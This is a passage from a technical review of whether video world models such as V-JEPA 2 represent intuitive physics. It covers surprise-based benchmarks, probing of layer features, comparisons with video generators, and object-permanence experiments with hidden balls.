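Many violations in these benchmarks, such as teleporting, involve unusual motion, so a model could produce a large error without representing objects at all.

Grace Hu, Nancy Kanwisher and RT Pramod tried to separate this explanation from physical understanding in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, a poster presented at the Vision Sciences Society's meeting in May 2026. They mirrored clips from GRASP and IntPhys left to right, turned them upside down or played them backwards. All three changes preserve the low-level statistics of motion, such as how much moves and how quickly. A mirrored clip is still physically possible, since a ball can roll left as easily as right. But an upside-down or reversed clip is usually impossible if it involves gravity or momentum. For example, it might show a ball falling upwards.

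If V-JEPA's prediction error measures physical understanding, it should rise for upside-down and reversed clips but not for mirrored ones. This happened on GRASP, but on IntPhys the error rose only for mirrored clips. The abstract gives no numbers, so the size of either effect is unclear.

The GRASP result is weaker evidence for physical understanding than it first appears. An upside-down room is unusual even if nothing in it moves, because the floor is at the top and the light comes from below. The reversed clips avoid this problem, but they are less informative on IntPhys, where some scenes look much the same forward and backward, such as when a screen rises in front of resting objects and then comes down. No physical expectation explains why mirroring a clip would raise the error, so the mirroring result suggests that on IntPhys the error responds at least partly to image features with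 no physical significance.

### A ball that stops or falls

Hristov and colleagues designed a more direct test, in which the same movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. A ball drops towards a small platform that is either solid or split by a gap, then either stops at the platform's height or keeps falling. The ball can stop only on the solid platform, because nothing would hold it up over the gap, and it can keep falling only through the gap.

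The researchers rendered 256 versions of this scene, varying the ball's size and position, the camera and the colours. V-JEPA 2 received the first second of each four-second clip. The ball reaches the platform about a fifth of a second later. For a given platform, the stopping and falling clips are identical during that first second, so the model makes the same prediction for both, and any difference in error comes from what happens afterwards.

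The researchers also used 24 separate versions of the scene to choose an error threshold, and classified a clip as impossible if its error reached that threshold. The last column shows how often clips reached it.

| Platform | What the ball does | Physically possible? | Average error | Counted as impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | Stops on the platform | Yes | Higher | 100% |
| Solid | Falls through the platform | No | Lower | 54% |
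| Gap | Stops in mid-air | No | Higher | 99% |
| Gap | Falls through the gap | Yes | Lower | 38% |

The error was larger when the ball stopped than when it fell, by 0.0067 on the solid platform and 0.0069 over the gap. The error therefore depended on how the ball moved, not on whether that movement was possible. Tinting the whole clip a different colour did not change this pattern.

The threshold's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of possible clips it accepts and the share of impossible clips it catches. Over the gap, it accepted 62% of possible clips and caught 99% of impossible ones, for a balanced accuracy of 80.7%. On the solid platform, it accepted 0% and caught 54%, for a balanced accuracy of 27.1%. The average over both settings is 53.9%, slightly above chance. Testing only the gap would have suggested that V-JEPA 2 understands support quite well.

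One simple explanation is that the predictor continues the ball's fall and gives little weight to the platform, so any ball that stops would produce a high prediction error. Hristov and colleagues do not establish the cause, but this explanation would fit the original V-JEPA's results on GRASP, where it did not clearly beat untrained networks on solidity. If it is correct, the experiment reveals a specific weakness in how V-JEPA 2 handles solid surfaces. The experiment did not test whether the model predicts that objects persist.

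### Still frames and changed colours

A clip with no motion should be about the easiest to predict. Hristov and colleagues tested this with a smaller version of V-JEPA 2 and 192 simulated videos from Physion++, a collection of scenes with collisions, falling dominoes and objects in water. They divided each video into 16-frame windows and made three still versions of each window by repeating its first, middle or last frame 16 times.

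The still versions had a higher average prediction error than the moving originals. In about 84% of windows, the original's error was no higher than the average of its still versions. The still clips were probably not a new kind of input for V-JEPA 2, which had also trained on motionless clips made from photographs.

This control is seriously limited because the encoder processed all 16 frames before the scoring program separated the context from the part to predict. Information about the later frames could therefore reach the predictor. The result shows that this version of the score does not simply measure how unexpected an event is, but it may not apply to tests in which the model receives only the earlier frames. The ball experiment is stronger evidence because it gave the model only those frames.

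Good predictions can also overstate a model's physical understanding, because most of a scene usually stays the same from one moment to the next. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2.1 scored 0.736 on a test of predicting the future, while a control with the same encoder but no predictor scored 0.444. The predictor raised the score, but about 60% of the score did not depend on it.

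Colour changes had inconsistent effects on prediction error. Tinting or darkening a whole window of the Physion++ videos slightly lowered V-JEPA 2's error, but changing a colour raised the error of models that predict the result of a robot's actions. For one of these models, DINO-WM, shifting the colours in a block-pushing task raised the average error by 0.050, while giving the model the opposite of the action that had produced the scene raised it by only 0.003. DINO-WM uses features from DINOv2, an encoder trained on photographs, so this sensitivity to colour also occurs with encoders trained on still images.

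The training method can affect how specifically a model's prediction error responds to impossible movement. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compares a new model, Fork-JEPA, with an earlier one called LeWorldModel. In each test, either an object teleported, which no action could cause, or something in the scene changed colour. In a simple navigation task, teleporting produced 7.5 times as large a response as recolouring in Fork-JEPA, but only 1.3 times as large in LeWorldModel. The gap between the models was much smaller in two manipulation tasks, where the ratios were 3.4 and 3.0 for Fork-JEPA and 2.5 and 1.9 for LeWorldModel. Prediction error can therefore be a fairly specific sign of impossible movement in some models and settings, which is a reason to check it separately for each model and setting.

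### What paired tests can still show

Hristov and colleagues' main finding comes from comparing matched clips with identical beginnings. On the solid platform, the possible clip had a higher average error than the impossible one. The 53.9% result can fairly be criticized as coming from an unnecessarily hard task, because it required one threshold for every scene. The usual benchmarks avoid this by comparing matched clips, as the main finding does, so the criticism doesn't apply to it.

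Groups of four videos are better than single pairs at exposing a prediction error that depends only on a ball's movement. Such an error will be right when the ball is over a gap and wrong when it is on a solid platform, so it scores 50% overall. IntPhys 2 groups its videos this way, so its near-chance scores are what such an error would produce.

The original IntPhys has the same structure, so V-JEPA could score highly there only if its error depended on how a clip's ending related to its beginning. When an object vanishes in plain view, an abrupt change could explain that dependence. But V-JEPA was also right on nearly all pairs in which a screen hid the violation, so this objection does not undermine its result on object permanence in simple scenes. The objection applies more strongly to the GRASP scores, because that benchmark's clips were not designed for matched comparisons.

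Even a correct answer on a pair can come from the wrong part of the picture. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the patches and moments in which each violation becomes visible, then compared the error there with the error over all the predicted patches. They used 150 pairs from Google DeepMind's set of synthetic videos. For a small V-JEPA partway through training, the two measures gave different answers on 43 pairs (28.7%). In 24 of these, only the local measure was right, so averaging over the whole picture had hidden a correct response. In the other 19, only the overall measure was right, so the extra error came from somewhere other than the violation.

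The two measures disagreed on about 11% of pairs once that model had finished training, so 28.7% is not a typical rate of disagreement. Local scoring did not help every model. On the continuity pairs, it raised the original V-JEPA's score from about 68% to 73% but lowered the score of a model trained on children's head-camera videos from about 80% to 54%. The second model's apparent success depended largely on prediction errors away from the event.

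A poor surprise score also does not prove that a model lacks the relevant information. The encoder may represent it while the predictor fails to use it, or averaging may hide a small difference in one part of the picture. Probes that Hristov and colleagues trained on V-JEPA 2's features for IntPhys 2 distinguished possible from impossible clips about 58% of the time. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports probe accuracies of roughly 55% to 68% on the same benchmark for several encoders and video generators. These modest figures show only that some information is available, not that the models predict that objects will obey physical laws.

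Most of these experiments also use computer-generated scenes, which differ from the natural videos that V-JEPA learned from. Hristov and colleagues' platform test covers just one kind of scene, with four camera positions and a few colours. Unfamiliar images might raise the error enough to hide a response to the physics. But this is unlikely to be the main reason for the poor results, because V-JEPA scored best on the original IntPhys, which looks far less realistic than IntPhys 2, and did much worse on InfLevel's real videos.

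## What can be read from the layers of video models

Probes can help show whether a poor surprise score comes from the encoder or from the predictor, because they use the encoder's features without the predictor. An encoder is a stack of layers (24 in the large version of V-JEPA 2), each of which updates the features of every patch. Researchers can also train a separate probe on each layer to find where in the stack a given kind of information becomes readable.

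### What a probe can learn by itself

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of probe on frozen models. For the linear probe, they averaged the features of all patches and frames into one list of numbers, $x$. The probe's score is $w^\top x + b$, and training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. The multilayer probe starts from the same average but has hidden layers, so it can combine features in ways that a weighted sum can't. The temporal attentive probe receives the unaveraged features of every patch at every moment. One attention layer compares patches across the clip, and another combines the results into an answer.

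A powerful probe can compute something that the encoder did not. In one IntPhys scene, a screen hides one or two objects and then comes down. Suppose the features record only the number of objects before, $n_1$, and after, $n_2$. A linear probe's score is then $a n_1 + c n_2 + b$. The scores for the two possible clips, (1, 1) and (2, 2), have the same sum as those for the two impossible clips, (1, 2) and (2, 1), namely $3a + 3c + 2b$, so no choice of weights can put both possible clips above both impossible ones. A multilayer probe can calculate $|n_1 - n_2|$ and classify all four correctly. But then the encoder has only counted the objects, and the probe has learned from the labels that the counts should match.

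Success with a linear probe is therefore better evidence that the encoder itself has related the beginning of a clip to its end. Punzo and colleagues also retrained their attentive probes with the labels shuffled within each pair or scene. One score fell from 95% to 10%, so the probes can't do well unless the features are related to the labels. The control does not show how much of that relation was computed by the encoder rather than the probe, because a probe that learned the rule from correct labels would also fail with shuffled ones.

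### Where physical information appears in V-JEPA 2

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 at three model sizes, using the original IntPhys. Linear probes were near chance in the early layers. Their accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle layers and fell again towards the output. The pattern was the same for permanence, shape and continuity, and it also appeared in the largest VideoMAEv2.

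Probes for detecting shuffled frames showed a similar jump at that point, but probes for counting objects, classifying photographs and recognising Something-Something actions did not, so depth alone does not explain the jump.

To study motion more precisely, Joseph and colleagues made 392 clips of a single ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Speed could be read from the earliest layers, but direction could be read reliably only from about a third of the way through the model. Before that point, information about direction is spread across patches and tied to particular places in the picture. After it, a single patch is often enough to read the direction, and a probe trained on one half of the picture starts to work on the other half.

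Many units in these layers respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and their preferred directions cover the full circle. A unit's response to a ball moving at angle $\theta$ roughly follows $\beta_0 + \beta_1\cos\theta + \beta_2\sin\theta$, so it falls off smoothly as the ball's path turns away from the preferred direction. Neuroscientists have found a similar arrangement in the visual cortex of primates.

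The models also encode direction with a lot of redundancy. After training a linear probe to read direction, Joseph and colleagues removed the part of the features it had used and trained another on the rest. They removed roughly 40 to 50 independent features this way before direction became unreadable. They then altered the features of test clips to make every ball appear to move at 90 degrees, and checked the result with a probe not used in the alteration. This probe's reading was 83 degrees from the target on average when the features were unaltered. The error was still more than 50 degrees when they altered the features along one to five of the earlier probes, but fell to 12 degrees when they used 20.

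In V-JEPA 2, the features that reveal the ball's direction overlap with those that reveal impossible events no more than randomly chosen sets of features would. The model therefore does not seem to work like a physics simulator, which would store one velocity for the ball and use it for every calculation. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention over short distances in the layers where the jump occurs and found that both sets of features depend on comparisons between nearby patches and moments. In the table, the value for direction is the share of variation that the probe explains, where 1 is perfect. One time step covers two frames.

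| Attention blocked | Direction | IntPhys | Photograph classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The last two rows support the idea that the two abilities are separate. In one, direction can still be read fairly well while IntPhys accuracy is at chance, and in the other, direction can barely be read but IntPhys accuracy remains above chance. Photograph classification is barely affected, though it too gets much worse when the blocked area is larger.

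The jump does not appear in harder scenes. Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, trained linear probes on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 to tell possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2, and the probes stayed near chance at every layer. Probes of the same kind recognised camera movements such as panning and zooming with average scores above 90, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The encoders' features therefore capture motion, but they don't linearly separate possible from impossible events in complex scenes.

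### Minimal pairs and the comparison of training methods

A probe or chatbot can also give correct answers for reasons unrelated to physics. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for chatbots that makes it harder to succeed this way. Its 55,000 multiple-choice questions draw on nine sources, including first-person video, recordings of robots and tests modelled on infant experiments. Each video is paired with a very similar one that has the same question but the opposite answer, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

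If the question is whether a ball's final position is plausible, a model that always answers yes, or that bases its answer on the room's appearance, will give the same answer for both videos and get no credit for the pair. Random guessing between two answers would earn credit on 25% of pairs. On the full benchmark, people scored 92.9% and the best open model at the time scored 40.2%.

Video encoders can't take questions, so Punzo and colleagues kept only the 4,943 pairs whose question amounts to "is this physically plausible?" They trained probes to label each video as plausible or implausible. They also trained probes on 151 IntPhys 2 scenes and tested them on 51 others. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips get higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones, which would happen by chance in about 17% of scenes.

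| Model | Training method | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | Minimal pairs, linear | Minimal pairs, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Latent prediction | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Latent prediction | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Latent prediction | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | Pixel reconstruction | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixel reconstruction | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
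| LTX-Video | Generation | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

No training method is consistently best. With attentive probes, V-JEPA does best on the minimal pairs and VideoMAE on IntPhys 2. VideoMAE's lead is uncertain, because each IntPhys 2 scene is worth two points and V-JEPA 2's score had a standard deviation of 12 points across three training runs. When Punzo and colleagues compared encoders of the same size, most differences between V-JEPA and VideoMAE models were not statistically significant. Larger encoders did not reliably do better than smaller ones.

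The type of probe affected scores on the minimal pairs more than the type of model did. V-JEPA scored 47.5% with a linear probe, 87.7% with a multilayer probe and 95.0% with an attentive probe. The encoder therefore preserves the information needed to judge these clips, but much of the comparison probably happens in the probe.

The 95% result is also weak evidence of general physical knowledge. Minimal pairs block shortcuts based on what the two videos share, but a model can still exploit an irrelevant difference between them. More than 95% of the adapted pairs come from InfLevel and GRASP, where untrained networks could sometimes use such differences. Punzo and colleagues also split each type of question between the training and test sets, so a probe could learn the visible signs of each violation from similar scenes. A stricter test would leave some kinds of violation out of the training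 set.

Three of the linear scores on IntPhys 2 are around 50%, where chance is 17%. The apparent conflict with Musa and colleagues' results may come from how the clips were compared. Punzo and colleagues compared four versions of one scene, whereas Musa and colleagues compared clips from all scenes at once. Differences between scenes can hide a weak signal when all scenes are compared together, as they did when Garrido and colleagues scored single videos.

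Even so, the attentive probes show that V-JEPA 2's low surprise-based scores on IntPhys 2 are not due only to missing information. In one run, its probe labelled 83% of individual clips correctly, while the model's prediction error was higher for the impossible clip in only 57.5% of pairs. The probe had the advantage of learning from 604 labelled clips, and people still did much better.

### Shuffled frames and single frames

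Punzo and colleagues then tested how much the probes relied on temporal information. They gave the trained probes clips with the frames in random order, and clips that repeated one randomly chosen frame. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, lists both among the controls that expose shortcuts. The table gives the attentive probes' scores from a single training run, so the scores on unaltered clips differ slightly from the averages above.

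| Model | IntPhys 2, normal | Shuffled | One frame | Minimal pairs, normal | Shuffled | One frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 66.7 | 39.2 | 15.7 | 95.1 | 72.1 | 10.6 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 78.4 | 54.9 | 17.6 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 21.5 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 15.7 | 94.9 | 81.2 | 15.5 |
| VideoMAE | 76.5 | 52.9 | 17.6 | 92.0 | 69.8 | 16.5 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 62.7 | 47.1 | 19.6 | 91.1 | 56.7 | 14.7 |
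| LTX-Video | 43.1 | 17.6 | 7.8 | 84.2 | 35.0 | 9.8 |

Using a single frame lowered V-JEPA 2's IntPhys 2 score by 61 points and left every model at about chance or below. The appearance of individual frames therefore can't explain the normal scores. Shuffling the frames lowered scores much less. Five of the six models remained well above chance on IntPhys 2, and V-JEPA 2.1's score did not drop.

One reason may be that many of these violations don't depend on the order of the frames. In the example with the screen, both impossible clips show one object in some frames and two in others, while each possible clip shows only one of those numbers. A probe can therefore recognise an impossible clip by comparing its frames, without knowing their order.

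The controls probably overstate how much order matters. Neither the encoders nor the probes were trained on shuffled clips, and unfamiliar input alone can lower a score. Retraining the probes on shuffled clips, as Hasson and colleagues did in their study of scientific video, would give a fairer estimate of how much is lost without the original order.

These results make a comparison with image-trained encoders more important, but Punzo and colleagues did not include one. An attentive probe on DINOv2 features could also compare frames, and if it scored as well as the probe on the video encoder, video training could not explain the results. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) cites the nearest figure, a score of 55.5% that another team obtained on IntPhys 2 with a linear probe on a frozen image encoder. That is barely above chance, but linear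 probes on video encoders often do little better.

### Why studies rank video generators differently

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports that three video diffusion models, WAN, CogVideoX and LTX-Video, contain more readable physical information than V-JEPA 2. However, LTX-Video came last when Punzo and colleagues used attentive probes.

A generator has no internal record of a real video to examine, so the researchers obtained one by running it backwards. A separate network first compresses the real clip into a smaller set of numbers, $Z_1$. In normal use, the generator moves from noise towards a clean clip in small steps, following a learned velocity $v$. In reverse, each step is

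$Z_{t_k} = Z_{t_{k+1}} - \Delta t \; v(Z_{t_{k+1}}, t_{k+1})$

The researchers took 100 such steps and trained linear probes on the generator's layers at the halfway point. On single videos from IntPhys and InfLevel, the probes averaged 81.3% accuracy across all of WAN's layers and 71.4% across all those of the large V-JEPA 2. Averaging over all layers may put V-JEPA 2 at a disadvantage, since Joseph and colleagues found almost no readable signal in the first third of its layers.

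The generators' advantage disappeared on IntPhys 2, where every model scored between roughly 55% and 68%. The generators did slightly better on tests of solidity, and the encoders did better on tests of whether objects keep their shape and appearance.

Much of the apparent conflict with Punzo and colleagues comes from the choice of probe. With linear probes, LTX-Video also had the highest score in their minimal-pairs test and was close to the top on IntPhys 2. It fell behind with attentive probes, which improved the encoders' scores much more than its own. Punzo and colleagues also used fewer frames per clip, 16 compared with the 97 that *The Invisible Hand of Physics* used for LTX-Video.

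Probe accuracy may also depend on how researchers obtain a generator's internal features. When the reverse process for WAN used 20 steps instead of 100, the generator could still reconstruct the video fairly well, but probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. Punzo and colleagues tested ten noise levels but do not describe using such a reverse process, so their features may contain a weaker signal.

### Information in the compressed frames

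Linear probes on the compressed frames performed at chance. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* concludes that the frames carry no physical signal and that the generator constructs this signal, but that conclusion is too strong. Ghorbani compressed the IntPhys clips with the same kind of network that WAN uses and confirmed that linear probes fail. He then divided the picture into a 4 by 4 grid and calculated the absolute change in each cell between consecutive compressed frames. A linear probe on these changes identified the impossible video in 78% of pairs.

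Like $|n_1 - n_2|$ in the example with the screen, the absolute value supplies a comparison that a linear probe can't make. The compressed frames therefore already contained the information. The generator calculates its features from those frames and the text prompt, so it can't add information about whether the clip is possible, but it can make that information much easier to read. On single videos, Ghorbani's probe was right only 62% of the time, well below WAN's average.

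Ghorbani also scored each clip by its largest change, with no training, and this did no better than chance. This makes it less likely that V-JEPA and DINO-world pass IntPhys merely because their errors rise sharply whenever something changes abruptly. The evidence is indirect, because the compressed frames differ from the features those models predict.

The full title of *The Invisible Hand of Physics* includes the claim that video diffusion models "know more than they show". Ghorbani tested a similar idea on models that generate human movement, which produce an estimate of the finished motion at every step. Simple comparisons suggested that the models' internal features held more information about balance and flight than the estimate did. When he used equally powerful and well-tuned probes on both, this advantage disappeared except for the rate at which a jumping body would fall, which was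 easier to read from the internal features only early in the process.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can find information that a model does not use. Joseph and colleagues altered V-JEPA 2's features so that another probe read a different direction from them, but they did not test whether the model then predicted a different future. Their results therefore do not show whether V-JEPA 2 uses the information. Blocking attention shows which calculations make the information readable, but this is also measured with a probe.

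*The Invisible Hand of Physics* comes closer to testing whether a model uses the information that probes can read from its layers. The researchers added noise to one layer of a video generator at a time, then used their probes to judge how plausible the generated video was. In WAN, physical plausibility was most readable at layer 22 of 30, but noise had the largest effect around layers 3 to 5. The most readable layer is therefore not necessarily the one that most affects the output. Noise in an early layer also disturbs every later one, so the experiment does not show that the early layers hold the physical information.

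Joseph and colleagues trained a new predictor on the features of each V-JEPA 2 layer and repeated the surprise test on IntPhys. Predictors using the middle layers did best, which fits the probe results. But a predictor using the earliest layer also did well, even though linear probes there were near chance. Joseph and colleagues attribute its success to learning in the predictor. As with DINO-world, a predictor trained on video can evidently learn relations that are not explicit in the encoder's features.

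## Whether a video model keeps track of a hidden ball

*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tests whether V-JEPA 2's predictor predicts a hidden object where it should be, by examining the predictor's output for the hidden place. Neither a surprise score averaged over the whole picture nor a probe on the encoder shows this directly. In most of the tests, the predictor stopped favouring a moving ball within 0.3 seconds of its disappearance.

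### Two versions of the same scene

In each test scene, a ball rolls across a textured background at 24 pixels a second. Halfway through the clip it either keeps rolling (the "present" world) or vanishes (the "absent" world). The two clips are identical up to that moment, and afterwards they differ only in the band along the ball's path. Four ball sizes, three numbers of moving distractor shapes and five random versions of each combination make 60 scenes. The test, which Xie and Alanwar call a belief probe, goes as follows:

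1. The encoder processes 32 frames, or about 4.3 seconds, starting half a second before the ball's disappearance. From that moment on, the program removes the patches in the band, so nothing the encoder receives shows which world it is. The picture contains no screen, and the ball is hidden only in the sense that its patches are missing.
2. The predictor estimates the features of the missing patches.
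3. The encoder processes both complete clips, which gives the correct features for each world.
4. For every time step of two frames (0.27 seconds), the researchers check which world's features are closer to the prediction at the place where the ball should be.

The main result is the share of scenes in which the prediction is closer to the present world. They also calculate a signed distance,

$e = \dfrac{\lVert \hat z - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat z - z_{\text{present}} \rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1}$

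where $\hat z$ is the prediction and the two other $z$ are the features of the two worlds. If the prediction is 0.50 from the absent world and 0.53 from the present one, and the worlds are 1.00 apart, $e$ is −0.03. A positive value means that the prediction is closer to the world with the ball.

A model that has forgotten the ball would fill the band with background, so its prediction would favour the ball in close to 0% of scenes, rather than the 50% expected from random guessing. Xie and Alanwar therefore ran a control in which they removed the same patches but never drew a ball. Any prediction that favours the ball in this control must result from a bias in the test.

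### How long the ball lasts

The table shows how often the predictor of ViT-H, the middle of three V-JEPA 2 sizes, favoured the ball.

| Scene | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 0.80 s | 1.07 s | 1.60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Control for the moving ball | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 42% | 52% | 35% |
| Control for the stationary ball | 67% | 23% | 7% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

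The smaller ViT-L and the larger ViT-g also lost track of the moving ball after one time step. The size of the ball made no real difference.

A stationary ball is easier because the predictor does not have to work out where it has gone. From half a second onwards, ViT-H still favoured the ball in only 41% of scenes on average, and the other two sizes in 13% to 16%. Copying the last visible features would have given about 97%, so the predictor lost information that was in the frame it had just received.

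Xie and Alanwar also hid the ball in an opaque box, which then moved or stayed still before opening. When the box moved, ViT-H favoured the ball in 5% of scenes after half a second and in none after two seconds. When the box stayed still, the share never exceeded 17%.

"Lost" is slightly too strong, because the prediction still differed depending on whether there had been a ball. For the moving ball, $e$ fell from +0.014 to −0.030 in the first time step, a small change that was enough to reverse nearly every decision. In the control, which had no ball, $e$ was −0.094. The difference lasted until the end of the clip, three and a half seconds after the ball disappeared.

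The trace may help explain how the same model can score 84.2% on IntPhys. Xie and Alanwar draw 360 pairs from 90 scenes, so they compare each possible clip in a scene's set of four with each impossible one. The errors below are invented, but the differences within each row match the measured values of $e$.

| Beginning of the clip | Error if a ball appears at the end | Error if no ball appears |
|---|---|---|
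| Ball | 0.515 (possible) | 0.485 (impossible) |
| No ball | 0.547 (impossible) | 0.453 (possible) |

This predictor favors an empty scene in both rows, but it would still score 75% because the impossible clip has the larger error in three of the four comparisons. Its only mistake is on the two clips that begin with a ball. A model can therefore do fairly well on paired clips without predicting that the ball is still there.

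### Information in the encoder that the predictor barely uses

A linear probe on the encoder's features was right every time about whether a ball was in view, even when the ball was only 8 pixels across. Detecting a visible ball doesn't require memory, so the closed box is a better test. Once the box was closed, a probe on the features of the box's own patches could tell whether there was a ball inside with 91% to 100% accuracy for the remaining three and a half seconds.

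The encoder processes all the frames in the clip together, so the box's features can include information directly from the earlier frames that show the ball going in. The probe therefore does not show that the encoder could carry this information from one clip to the next. But the predictor uses the same features, so its failure is harder to attribute to missing information.

Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output for the opened box to check that the difference did not come from using two kinds of test. The probe detected a ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none later. A new probe trained on the predictor's output still distinguished these scenes from the controls at least 99% of the time. The ball's history therefore affects the prediction, but not in the form the encoder uses to represent a visible ball.

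This suggests that the main weakness is in the predictor, at least for simple rendered objects. It also fits Yuan and colleagues' small gain from giving a frozen predictor easier access to early frames. The encoder also has trouble with real hands. When Xie and Alanwar added a coin to video of an open palm, a probe could detect it 75–89% of the time. Once the hand closed, accuracy fell to 56–59%, slightly above chance.

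### Filling in from neighbouring patches

Xie and Alanwar suggest that the way V-JEPA hides patches during training may be the cause. Each hidden block stays in one place throughout the clip, so the model never has an earlier view of that place, but it can often use the surrounding patches from the same moment. In the ball test, the surrounding patches show only background, and continuing it produces an empty band.

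One experiment supports this explanation by showing the ball again at the end of the clip. A predictor that connected the ball's two appearances should place it in the hidden time steps between them. ViT-H's prediction changed only in the last hidden time step, just before the ball reappeared, where the share favouring the ball rose from 0% to 15%.

If this explanation is right, the model should also rely more on the past when fewer neighbours are visible. Xie and Alanwar tested this by hiding a block ahead of the ball in every frame, as in training. The ball rolled into the block after 2.1 seconds in view. With the rest of the picture visible, ViT-H favoured the ball in 52% of scenes one time step after entry and in 30% after two. They then hid a random 90% of the remaining patches outside the ball's approach, close to the proportion hidden in training. ViT-H now favoured the ball in at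 least 87% of scenes for 1.1 seconds, compared with 2% in the control after the first step.

ViT-H can therefore use the ball's past motion, and the 0.3-second figure applies when most of the picture is visible. ViT-L and ViT-g did not improve when the picture was sparser, and Xie and Alanwar do not explain why. A higher frame rate made little difference to ViT-H, which still lost track of the ball after about 0.3 seconds at 30 frames a second.

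### Retraining with other masks and videos

If masks that stay in one place cause the problem, training with other masks should fix it, and more training with the same masks should not. Training with other masks did fix it, but so did more training with the same ones.

Xie and Alanwar trained three copies of the ViT-H predictor for 3,000 steps on rendered scenes of moving objects. The masks hid blocks throughout the clip for one copy, blocks from some moment to the end for another, and every patch after some frame for the third. All three copies then favoured a moving ball for 1.3 to 1.6 seconds and kept a stationary one to the end of the clip, but none kept a ball in a box. In the training scenes, an object that enters a hidden area always keeps moving, so continuing its path was correct with every mask. The similar results across masks agree with Garrido and colleagues' finding that the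 choice of mask had little effect on IntPhys scores.

The researchers then trained both the encoder and the predictor of ViT-L for 16,000 steps on natural video. Two of the runs below used first-person and robot recordings of objects being handled, and another used 2,435 humorous and creative clips from the internet. The last three columns show which of three worlds the prediction was closest to after 0.8 seconds: one with the ball still moving, one with the ball stopped where it was last visible, and one with no ball.

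| Training of ViT-L | Moving ball at 0.80 s | Stationary ball at 1.07 s | Moving | Stopped | Gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 2% | 12% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Fixed blocks, handling video, first run | 90% | 28% | 45% | 37% | 18% |
| Fixed blocks, handling video, second run | 82% | 37% | 27% | 57% | 17% |
| Fixed blocks, internet video | 90% | 15% | 72% | 17% | 12% |
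| Several kinds of mask | 32% | 100% | 10% | 82% | 8% |

The fixed blocks are the kind of mask used to train the released model, yet here training with them produced over a second of memory for a moving ball, so they cannot be the whole cause. Xie and Alanwar's training also differed from the original in clip length, the share of patches hidden and other details, and they did not test which difference mattered.

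After training with the mixture of masks, the predictor instead usually placed the ball where it had last been visible, which works for a stationary ball but not for a moving one. Training only the ViT-H predictor on natural video, mostly with blocks that vanish partway through, had a similar effect. This predictor favoured the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but after 0.8 seconds its prediction matched a stopped ball in 77% of scenes and a moving one in 18%. A high score for "present" therefore does not guarantee that the model predicts the ball in the right place.

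These experiments show that a model that uses latent prediction can retain information about hidden objects. The result depends heavily on training, since models that had all learned from video either lost the ball, represented it as stationary or represented it as still moving.

### Teaching containment

Of these runs, only the one with several kinds of mask taught the predictor that a ball stays in a moving box. A tenth of that run's training batches showed containers. To teach this directly, Xie and Alanwar rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box, misses it, leaves the frame or never appears. When the box opened, the program usually hid its interior from the predictor, which had to fill it in. The encoder stayed frozen.

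After 3,000 steps, ViT-H favoured the ball in every scene, whether the box moved or stayed still, even after 2.9 seconds. In two controls, one where the box never contained a ball and one where a ball left the frame just as the box closed, it favoured the ball in at most 2% of scenes. The predictor had therefore not simply learned to put a ball in every box.

A perfect score is less impressive because the test scenes came from the same program as the training scenes. With natural video as the background, the score was still 85% to 97%. The training also made the predictor too confident. In the test without a box, it still favoured the ball in at least 65% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds, even though the last frames showed that the ball had gone.

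Teaching a model the same thing with real hands was harder. A predictor trained on clips of hands that had either held a coin or never held one learned a shortcut: it predicted a coin whenever one had been in the hand earlier, even if someone had removed it before the hand closed. Xie and Alanwar eliminated the shortcut by adding such cases to the training data and also training the encoder. The model then separated all three situations on held-out clips, though the two main test sets had only eight and four events.

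In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea by training a 16-billion-parameter video generator on 1.5 million rendered clips that included objects hidden in closed, moving or swapped containers. Twenty people compared its continuations with other models' without knowing which was which, and it ranked first among the four models that continue a given video. This test has the same weakness as the box test, because its 300 questions came from the same 150 scene programs as the training clips.

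### Why the IntPhys score rises

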